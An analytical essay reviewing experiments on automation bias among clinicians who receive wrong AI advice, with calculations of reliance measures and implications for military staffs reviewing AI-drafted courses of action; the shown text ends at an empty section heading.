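# Clinicians who follow wrong AI diagnoses, and what this implies for officers reviewing AI-drafted courses of action

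## How AI advice is tested on clinicians, and how a staff reviews a course of action

Hospitals use AI systems that read scans, mark suspicious findings or propose a diagnosis, while a physician makes the final decision. This arrangement works only if the physician notices when the system is wrong. To test this, researchers give clinicians cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and compare their answers with answers given without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such work, describes a 2023 mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

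Armed forces face a similar problem. A military staff plans an operation by drafting several candidate plans, called courses of action, and a language model can now write such drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, expects faster planning and a lighter load on the staff, but warns against relying too much on the output. Researchers have begun to test AI drafts with officers and cadets, but much of the evidence on how experts handle wrong machine advice comes from medicine.

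### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means following a machine's output when the other available evidence should have led to a different answer. It can lead a physician to act on a wrong suggestion, which is an error of commission, or to miss a tumour because the software did not mark it, which is an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, where the automation involved no AI, and also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted diagnosis.

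Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine written cases in a simulated hospital system. Every case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software raised an alert on that drug in three cases. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised an alert on a safe one. In the other three, it checked nothing, and the students knew this.

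| Share of cases in which students... | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| left out a safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The instructions warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check against a drug reference built into the same system. The students therefore had evidence for a different answer at hand, as the definition of automation bias requires. They were not specialists, and the alerts did not come from a modern AI model, but later work with specialists and AI found the same kind of error. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They found that wrong AI advice overturned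 correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%.

Anchoring is a wider phenomenon. A judgment stays too close to an answer that the person saw early, whoever or whatever supplied it. Radiologists anchor on one another: *Why we still miss breast cancers*, *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026)

 describes readers who stay fixed on an initial diagnosis, often because they lean on a previous report, their own or a colleague's. No machine need be involved.

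Psychologists measure the weight a person gives to advice by dividing how far the person's estimate moves toward the advice by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's weight, but experts still gave slightly more weight to their own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about half is generally a rational use of independent, well-meant advice, so a weight this large does not by itself prove bias. They also note that people on average move only about 30% of the way toward advice.

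A single experiment often cannot separate automation bias from anchoring, because the expert sees the AI's number before deciding. An expert who moves towards that number may be deferring to the machine, or might have moved towards any number shown at that point, and the data would look the same either way. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias and use one measure of reliance as a proxy for both.

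To separate anchoring from deference to machines, an experimenter has to vary the source and hold the number fixed. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of sports assessments, uses this design. Participants see a high or a low reference value, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. If the value shifts their assessments equally under both labels, that would point to anchoring. A larger shift under the AI label would suggest deference to machines.

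A count of changed answers doesn't separate people who changed because the AI pointed to something they had overlooked, which is good practice, from people who trusted the AI more than their first judgment. Asking them why they changed helps a little. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed a rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Their answers split fairly evenly between those two reasons and a third group that was other or unclear.

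### Reader studies, vignettes and planted errors

In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same set of medical images. In a typical one, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. A vignette trial replaces the patient with a written case, as in the prescribing experiment. Vignettes suit questions about diagnosis and treatment. They also resemble staff work more closely than reader studies do, because a planner also reads a description of a situation and writes an answer.

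Good systems make too few errors for a short experiment to catch many, so experimenters plant errors or pick cases that the system gets wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was right 86% of the time. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. In the prescribing experiment, the alerts were also wrong in half the cases that had them. This gives plenty of data on wrong advice, but the overall score in such an experiment doesn't predict how well people would do with the same system at work.

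Three conditions are worth comparing: no advice, right advice and wrong advice. In an invented example, clinicians score 70% alone, 80% with right advice and 45% with wrong advice, so wrong advice lowers their score by 25 points. A study without the unaided condition would show only the 35-point gap between right and wrong advice. A careless reader would attribute the whole gap to the harm from wrong advice, although 10 of those points are the gain from right advice.

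On the same numbers, the AI helps readers on average only if it is wrong in fewer than 10 out of 35 cases, or about 29%, because right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice takes away 25. If it is wrong in half the cases, as in the experiments above, the readers average 62.5% and the AI looks harmful. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, they average 76.5% and it looks useful. This calculation assumes that the cases are equally hard and that readers follow the advice equally often at both error rates. They may not, since *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which people relied too much on highly capable systems and too little on weaker ones.

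The unaided baseline also helps researchers avoid blaming the AI for errors that people make anyway. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable with AI, and the same number without it. Without the unaided readings, a researcher might have attributed the other 11 to the AI. Sánchez therefore treats a trial that lacks the comparison its conclusion needs as a source of hypotheses, however well it was otherwise run.

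### Counting what advice gains and loses

Group averages do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. For that, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant answer, see the advice and answer again. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Two shares come out of the rest:

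- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Let a be the share of all cases with the person wrong and the AI right, and b the share with the person right and the AI wrong. The change in accuracy that the advice brings about is then

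net effect = a × (relative AI reliance) − b × (1 − relative self-reliance).

The first term counts the mistakes the advice corrected, and the second counts the right answers it changed to wrong ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a physician working alone is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the AI in 80. In 20 cases only the AI is right, and in 10 only the physician, so a is 0.20 and b is 0.10. If the physician accepts half of the useful corrections and rejects 70% of the harmful ones, the advice corrects 10 cases and makes 3 wrong. Accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, still below the AI's 80%.

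The formula also shows why an average can hide a serious weakness. When the AI is very accurate, b is small, so a physician who gives in to nearly every wrong suggestion loses little accuracy overall. But the formula counts cases without weighting them by the harm each one does. It also assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, and that nobody reaches a right answer after they and the AI were both wrong.

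Another difficulty is that many workplaces never record a first, unaided answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who do give one may anchor on it, which would make them look more resistant to advice than they are in daily work. The two shares also rely on hindsight. If an AI is more accurate than a person, and the person can't detect any pattern in its errors, the best policy is to follow it every time, yet each wrong answer the person accepts still counts against them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding for broadly similar reasons, and proposes measuring people against a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The two shares are still useful for describing what people did, but less so for judging whether it was sensible.

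### How a staff develops and checks a course of action

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course-of-action development, course-of-action analysis, comparison, approval and orders production. The list has been stable for decades. The Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists the same seven steps as The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial guide for officers.

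The staff first works out what the mission demands and what stands in its way. It then develops several courses of action, each a sketch and a short narrative of who does what, where and for what purpose. The US Marine Corps has a closely related process, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* sets out the middle of it in some detail. The commander gives guidance at the start, including the intent of the operation and the risk to accept. The planners brief a rough version of each course of action, then refine it and add supporting concepts. Each one has to pass five tests:

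- Feasible: it can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources available.
- Acceptable: the result is worth the cost.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the task and serves its purpose.
- Distinguishable: it differs from the other courses of action.
- Complete: it covers all the tasks.

These tests only screen out unworkable plans. To choose among the rest, the commander sets a second group of criteria before the wargame, according to Marine Corps University's *COA Development*. The commander in its example chooses tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations, the effect on the enemy's main sources of strength, and likely casualties. In the wargame, the staff plays each course of action against the enemy's probable responses, using estimates from specialists such as logisticians. The staff then compares the remaining courses of action, often in a table of weighted scores, and the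 commander approves one. The weighting is easy to get wrong. An April 2016 change to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) corrected errors in its instructions for weighting.

More people therefore review a plan than review most scans. Planners, specialists and the commander can each object at several points, though they may not use those chances well. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for commanders and staffs, was written to reverse "negative MDMP trends" seen in training exercises, and it describes an involved commander and a practised staff as essential to the process. A fair test of AI drafts would have to compare them with what real staffs produce unaided, not with the process as the manuals describe it.

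A staff can use a language model at almost any step, whether to summarise the mission, propose courses of action, suggest enemy reactions for the wargame, fill in the comparison table or write the order. Course-of-action development is the closest match to the clinical experiments, because there the model proposes an answer and the staff decides whether to keep it. The staff would make an error of commission if it approved a draft that depends on a bridge too weak for the unit's vehicles, and an error of omission if it overlooked a task that the draft left out. The test of completeness reveals the missing task only if the staff checks the draft against its own list of tasks. If the model also wrote that list during mission analysis, both documents may omit the same task.

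A staff that sketches its own course of action before seeing the model's draft also leaves a record of its unaided judgment, so an observer can see what changed after the draft arrived. Without that record, no one can calculate the staff's relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

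## Wrong AI readings shown to radiologists of different experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with the help of what looked like a new AI product. The system was a sham with a convincing interface, and the researchers supplied its suggestions themselves. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the program loaded each mammogram, appeared to evaluate it and displayed a heatmap that the reader could switch off. Sánchez considers the study's result the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in diagnosis.

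The AI suggested the right category for every mammogram in the first set of 10, which gave the readers a reason to trust it. In the second set of 40, it suggested the wrong category for 12. The researchers compared how often readers at three levels of experience gave the correct category after right and wrong suggestions. The table uses two trade reports on the experiment. The average years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and the average months of reading mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

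| Readers | Years of experience | Months of mammography | Correct after right suggestion | Correct after wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 2.8 | 5 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 5.4 | 13 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced (5) | 15.2 | 129.6 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The groups scored almost the same when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the beginners chose the correct category about one time in five, and even the most experienced readers chose it less than half the time.

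Diagnostic Imaging reports that the beginners gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill at grading a two. Anyone who holds both beliefs has good reason to follow the system. Average reading time also fell during the experiment for both beginners and experienced readers, perhaps because of practice or because they were checking less. Dratsch and colleagues worry about the second possibility, and Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes their warning that radiologists who come to trust an AI may "stop critically engaging" with its results.

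### What the missing baseline leaves open

Dratsch and colleagues did not test readers without AI, a limitation they acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so part of each gap in the table comes from right advice improving scores. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions happened to be harder, readers would have scored lower on them even without AI. Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compares each reader with himself or herself, but that comparison is between right and wrong advice and doesn't show how the reader would have scored unaided.

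It is still very likely that the wrong suggestions made the beginners less accurate. A completed BI-RADS assessment falls into one of five categories, so blind guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The beginners scored 19.8% after wrong suggestions, and radiologists with five months of mammography experience should do better than guess. The evidence of harm is weaker for the very experienced radiologists. Their score of 45.5% might be far below what they would have managed alone or, on a dozen difficult mammograms, fairly close to it.

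A simple model gives an idea of what the missing baseline might be. Suppose a reader follows the suggestion in a share f of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise uses his or her own judgment, which is right with probability p. Then

accuracy after right suggestions = f + (1 − f) × p

accuracy after wrong suggestions = (1 − f) × p.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f, so on this model the gap in the table is simply the share of cases in which readers followed the suggestion. Dividing the second line by 1 − f gives p, the unaided accuracy that nobody measured. The published percentages then imply the following:

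| Readers | Share of suggestions followed | Unaided accuracy | Points gained from right suggestions | Points lost to wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 30 | 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 24 | 32 |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 10 | 26 |

If the model is roughly right, the very experienced radiologists followed the system much less often than the beginners did, but their accuracy fell almost as much when it was wrong, because they would have got more answers right on their own. Their accuracy also rose only a third as much when the system was right. The model is crude because it treats all the mammograms as equally hard and assumes that readers can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the others, the real losses were smaller than it estimates. The experiment gives better support to the claim that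 experienced radiologists follow advice less often than to the claim that they lose less accuracy by following it.

A second experiment by several of the same researchers came closer to providing a baseline. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists grade both breasts in 15 mammograms. The sham AI was wrong on 8 of the 30 breasts, usually by a single category. Radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They had to click a button to see a suggestion, and when they didn't click, they were right 61% of the time. But they chose when to go without help, and the breasts they graded correctly without it were mostly either plainly normal or plainly abnormal, so 61% may overstate their unaided accuracy.

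The readers' mistakes in this second experiment also went in the same direction as the AI's. When the AI's category was too low, 73% of the readers' ratings were also too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. Hard images alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although a reader who misrates a breast in the top category can only rate it too low. *Automation bias* in the strict sense requires this kind of match. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents, counts an answer as biased only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

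### The same X-rays with and without planted errors

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided for each patient whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they received results from a sham AI, "normal" or "abnormal", which an experimenter also read aloud. The results were wrong for 12 patients, with four cancer patients labelled "normal" and eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal".

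The sham results were identical in all three AI sessions, but the accompanying information differed. In one session the experimenter told the radiologists that the hospital record would keep the AI's result, and in another that it would not. In the last session the record kept the result, and the system drew a box around anything it marked as abnormal.

| Session | Cancers missed, of the 4 that the AI passed as normal | Healthy patients sent for CT, of the 8 that the AI flagged |
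|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the AI wrongly flagged healthy patients, the radiologists' error rate was 86%, but the false alarms account for only about 35 percentage points of that. Working alone, the same radiologists had already wanted a CT scan for about half of those patients. They missed almost none of the four cancers when working alone, so nearly all of the 33% miss rate with the AI is an effect of the wrong result. These losses are about as large as the ones the simple model implies for the mammogram readers, though the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

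The analysis covers only five radiologists, because a sixth guessed that the experimenter was interested in the readers' behaviour. Each percentage for the missed cancers is based on just 20 readings, and the 95% confidence interval for unaided false alarms runs from 19% to 82%. All six readers appear, from their initials, to have co-written the paper, although the researchers hid its purpose from them until the end. The unaided session always came first and the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of any difference between them. Even so, this is better evidence of harm than the larger mammography experiments, because it directly compares the same people on the same images.

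Keeping the AI's result on file may make radiologists more likely to follow it, which complicates the popular remedy of making them feel accountable. In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists sent more healthy patients for CT when they believed the AI's result would stay on file (86.0% against 80.5%). They also missed more cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that agreeing with the AI feels safer when a lawyer could later discover a disagreement. Two of the nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* volunteered that they would feel bound to follow up a finding the AI had marked even if they doubted it.

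Accountability may therefore make people either less or more likely to follow the AI, depending on whether they expect to answer for the outcome or for overruling the AI. A headquarters that archives the AI's draft with the final plan could unintentionally discourage officers from overruling it, because an officer who struck out a paragraph that later proved correct would be easy to identify.

### How far expertise protects

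Five radiologists are too few to compare by experience. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, but it divided them evenly into three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three board-certified radiologists and three board-certified neuroradiologists. The AI was a commercial program already in routine use at a radiology practice. The researchers took real errors from the practice's records, using ten scans on which the program had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, and added ten scans with correct marks. Before the first session, they showed the readers five correct examples to build trust. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself, which should make anchoring more likely.

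The false alarms had a strong effect on the residents. They rated 19 of 30 readings of the harmless vessels as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. The middle group went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the most experienced group stayed at 19. Recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan showed the same pattern, rising from 9 to 21 among the residents and going from 8 to 6 among the neuroradiologists.

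The AI may have swayed some ratings even though the total didn't change, since a few could have moved up and others down. Thirty readings by three people could also be too few to detect a modest effect. But the contrast with the residents is large, and the neuroradiologists did not ignore the AI altogether, since they read faster with it, averaging 118 seconds instead of 154.

The neuroradiologists probably resisted the wrong AI readings better than the experienced mammogram readers because they had something more definite to check. A neuroradiologist can follow a marked vessel through the scan and see that it is only a loop, but a radiologist has no equally definite way to tell that a shadow on a mammogram belongs in category 3 and not category 4. Greater seniority doesn't explain the difference, since the neuroradiologists had between 4 and 14 years in their subspecialty and the very experienced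 mammogram readers averaged more than ten years of mammography. Sánchez gives a similar explanation for why AI tends to help in tasks where clinicians can easily inspect what the system flagged, and presents it as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

The type of error may matter too. The aneurysm readers faced only false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues also found the clearest difference between experience groups when the suggested category was too high. Their measure of bias towards the suggestion then averaged 4.0 for beginners, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the very experienced. So experts in both studies resisted false alarms better than beginners. Neither result shows how well experts cope with false reassurance, and the missed cancers in Bernstein and colleagues' study are a reason for caution there.

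Inexperienced readers also gain the most when the AI is right. In the aneurysm study, AI raised the share of real aneurysms that residents found from 69% to 100%, while neuroradiologists already found 94% without it. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for junior residents, 4.3 for senior residents and 1.6 for consultants, though the consultants' gain was not significant. A systematic review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reports the same tendency in several papers, though many of its experience groups consisted of a single reader. A readiness to accept advice would explain both the larger gains and the larger losses. Keeping AI away from beginners would therefore protect them from its errors but deny them much of its benefit.

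Experience made less difference in studies with larger samples. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. The latter often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant received eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a proposed diagnosis. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. These shares imply that the radiologists rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 38%.

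Specialist training helped, but more than a quarter of the specialists caught neither error. Radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall, but neither years in practice nor any other characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured, such as attitude to AI, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Some of the physicians who always followed it had good overall scores. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found no significant difference in average error between radiologists with more and less practice in mammography. About two-thirds of Gaube's radiologists were under 35, and more than half of Rezazade Mehrizi's 92 readers graded fewer than ten mammograms a week, so an effect of long practice would be hard to detect in either sample.

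Expertise protects only partially against wrong advice. It helps most when the expert can check a specific claim against the image, but many errors remain when the advice is a matter of degree. Experience of the particular task may also matter more than seniority. The middle group in the mammography experiment averaged 5.4 years of experience but only 13 months of reading mammograms, and after wrong suggestions they scored just five points above the beginners. With 11 people in each group, this is only a hint. If the same is true of planning, a colonel with twenty years of service who has never planned a river crossing would be less protected against a bad crossing plan than his rank suggests.

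### The same advice from a machine and from a colleague

All of these readers might have followed wrong advice from anyone, not just from an AI, and Gaube and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. Human experts prepared all of the advice, right and wrong. The researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, "a well-trained, deep-learning-based artificial intelligence (AI) model", and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions claimed a performance record on a par with experts in the field. Each participant saw only one label, so that nobody could compare the two and guess the purpose of the experiment.

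The label made no significant difference to accuracy for radiologists or other physicians. But radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. This experiment also had no unaided condition, but comparing the labels doesn't require one.

Participants said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis and, if not, supplied another. The researchers counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the participant's alternative was also wrong. Someone who agreed with everything would have scored 75%. The score really measures how often people accepted advice. That is adequate for comparing labels, but it probably overstates how many patients would have received the right diagnosis after bad advice.

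Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower in quality on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label, but they followed it just as often. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between the two labels. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in radiologists' ratings may have been too small to affect their decisions, or that the radiologists gave the answer they thought was expected of them.

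Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI directly. Before the task, three groups watched a video on the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both, and a control group watched none. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that sceptics are less likely to follow wrong AI output. Surveying officers on how far they trust a language model would be a poor way to predict whether they would catch its mistakes.

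Gaube and colleagues think that the proposed diagnosis may have anchored their participants and led them to look for features that fitted it. If so, much of what researchers call automation bias in image reading is a general susceptibility to advice received before forming a view. Sánchez also concludes that over-reliance is not specific to machines. The evidence supports this for the situation that Gaube and colleagues tested, but each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the labels. The experiment also dates from 2021, before physicians had much experience using language models, and a label that had little effect on them then might have more now.

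Labeling advice as human or AI doesn't reproduce the other differences between the two sources. A physician usually looks at a case before asking a colleague for a view, and the two can then argue about it. An AI system may show its answer on every case, unasked, before the physician has looked. Even if a piece of AI advice has no more influence than a piece of human advice, people who work with such a system may see far more advice, and see it when it anchors them most.

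The experiment fits a military staff less well, because the alternative to an AI draft there is usually a draft by a junior officer, whereas Dr. Johnson was an experienced specialist with a record equal to the AI's. A major who reviews a captain's course of action expects mistakes, may know which ones this captain tends to make, and can ask him to explain his choices. The major might well read the captain's draft more suspiciously than a model's, particularly if the model's is better written. That difference would come more from the source's standing than from whether it was a machine, and Gaube and colleagues deliberately held standing constant.

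This result suggests that when reviewers approve a flawed draft from a language model, the model's involvement may not be the reason, because they might have approved the same flaws from a person. A fair trial would give comparable staffs the same flawed course of action, attributed to a language model for some, a captain for others and an experienced planner for the rest. If the staffs missed the flaws equally often in all three cases, the remedy would be to improve how staffs review drafts in general. If they missed more flaws when the draft was attributed to the model than to the captain, but no more than when it was attributed to the planner, the problem would be that they treat the model as a senior colleague.

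## AI advice shown before and after the clinician's own judgment

In most of these experiments, the radiologists saw the AI's answer before deciding on their own, so an obvious precaution is to have them decide first. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested both orders with six breast radiologists. Each radiologist read the same 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024: alone, then with the AI's suggested category, then with the category and a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on most.

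The AI was real, unlike the sham that Dratsch and colleagues used. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers left 70% of its categories alone and shifted the other 30% by one step, making them wrong but not obviously so, without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw the AI's answer first in 180 of the readings with a shifted category, and saw it after giving their own answer in the other 180.

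| Order | What the researchers counted | AI category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Reader followed the wrong category | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI second | Reader gave up a correct first answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Committing to an answer first seems to have protected the radiologists very little. The two rates in the category-only session differ by four readings, which is consistent with a true difference anywhere from 12 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against it.

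### What the two rates measure

The researchers call the AI-first rate automation bias and the AI-second rate anchoring. The second name is confusing because radiologists normally use "anchoring" to mean the opposite mistake, clinging to an initial diagnosis, which is how *Why we still miss breast cancers* uses it. A clinician who clung to an initial diagnosis would have kept the correct first answer and scored zero on the AI-second measure.

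The term "anchoring" makes more sense if the AI's category is the anchor. *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) describes radiologists who form a starting judgment from outside information and then adjust it. Here, though, the radiologists had already made a judgment when they saw the AI's category. Dropping a right answer for a machine's wrong one is a plain case of automation bias.

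The AI-first rate is harder to interpret because it doesn't distinguish deference to the AI from anchoring, and because the 65 readings probably include a few in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI.

The AI-second rate has a different problem. The researchers divided by all 180 readings, but a reader could abandon a right answer only if their first answer was right. Working alone, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the mammograms for which the researchers had left the AI's category unchanged. If their first answers here were about as good, roughly 155 of the 180 were correct and they abandoned 39% of those, which would make their relative self-reliance about 0.61.

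Neither rate gives the number of wrong final answers, which matters most when choosing whether to show AI advice before or after the reader's own judgment. The 61 don't include readers who were wrong at first and stayed wrong. The similar rates therefore don't prove that the order is irrelevant, but they do show that readers often abandoned a correct answer they had already given when the AI disagreed.

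The most experienced radiologists followed the wrong category somewhat less often than the least experienced, whether the AI's advice came before or after their own judgment. When the AI came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong category in 41.7% of readings and the two most experienced in 30.0%. When the AI came second, the rates were 38.3% and 28.3%. With two people in each group, these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their experience.

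### How much the heatmaps helped

The heatmaps appear to have halved both kinds of error, but all the radiologists seem to have done the sessions in the same order, with the heatmaps last. By then they had seen every mammogram twice. They had also spent a whole session with an AI that was wrong on at least three mammograms in ten, and may have learned to discount it. The gaps of a month or more between sessions would make them forget individual images, but not necessarily their opinion of the AI.

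Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the heatmaps if every reader used the heatmaps in the last session. The same doubt applies to the unaltered mammograms, where accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with heatmaps. Giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third would have largely solved the problem.

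The planted errors may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they are. The heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM, which works backwards through the network to find which parts of the image contributed to its output. The researchers shifted the category after the network had produced it, so the heatmap presumably still matched the original category, and a radiologist could notice that it didn't match the new one. When a network makes a real mistake, the heatmap and the category come from the same faulty computation, so the heatmap may support the mistake. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows where the AI looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

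The published statistics also disagree about the size of the improvement with heatmaps. In the AI-first readings, 65 of 180 (36%) were biased without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (18%) with them, which gives an odds ratio of 0.38. But AuntMinnieEurope reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, which would correspond to a fall from 36% to about 24%. The AI-second readings have a similar discrepancy, with an odds ratio of 0.41 from the counts and 0.61 after adjustment.

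Adjusting for differences between readers and mammograms is unlikely to explain why the published odds ratio differs from the simple calculation. When every reader sees every case under both conditions, that adjustment usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, and this one moved closer. The published 95% confidence interval is 0.44 to 0.71. A simple calculation from the 360 AI-first readings gives 0.23 to 0.62, which is about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios. Halving the width takes roughly four times as much data, so the model probably included other readings, perhaps those with unaltered categories, where a heatmap had fewer errors to prevent. Confirming this would require the model's specification. The error rate fell between the two sessions by either estimate, but it is unclear how much of the fall the heatmaps caused.

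### Why pathologists seemed to resist

Rosbach and colleagues found a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%, among the 28 pathology experts who estimated tumour-cell percentages. They also used a real AI and planted no errors. The AI made mistakes because they had trained it on one set of breast-cancer images and tested it partly on images from other sources. About half of its 20 estimates were very accurate, and the rest were off by varying amounts.

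An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the share of tumour cells that a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing. A reading showed automation bias if the expert's first estimate, made alone, was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was also wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 readings. In another 29, the AI was right and the expert changed a wrong estimate to a correct one. So with the AI's advice, the experts lost slightly more correct decisions than they gained, even though their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

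The researchers conclude that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, whether the AI was right or wrong. They note that the pathologists switched to the AI's assessment in only 67 of 560 readings. But the 560 include readings in which the pathologist and the AI already agreed, and so had no contradictory suggestion to accept. Showing reluctance requires knowing how often they disagreed.

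The measure of anchoring, which here too means movement towards the AI, suggests much less reluctance. The researchers fitted a model that predicts each expert's final estimate, and found a weight of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. An expert who first said 60% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically settle near 50%. That is a large shift, but it doesn't cross the 25% line, so it couldn't count as automation bias.

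The experts also gave the AI more weight when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate (0.74, against 0.30 when it was further away). Some of that difference would probably appear even if they had ignored the AI, because an expert whose first estimate was far off by chance will tend to do better on a second look, and so land nearer to an accurate AI. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI, so it can't show how much people change their minds anyway. For the same reason, some of the 38 harmful changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

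### Why the two rates are so far apart

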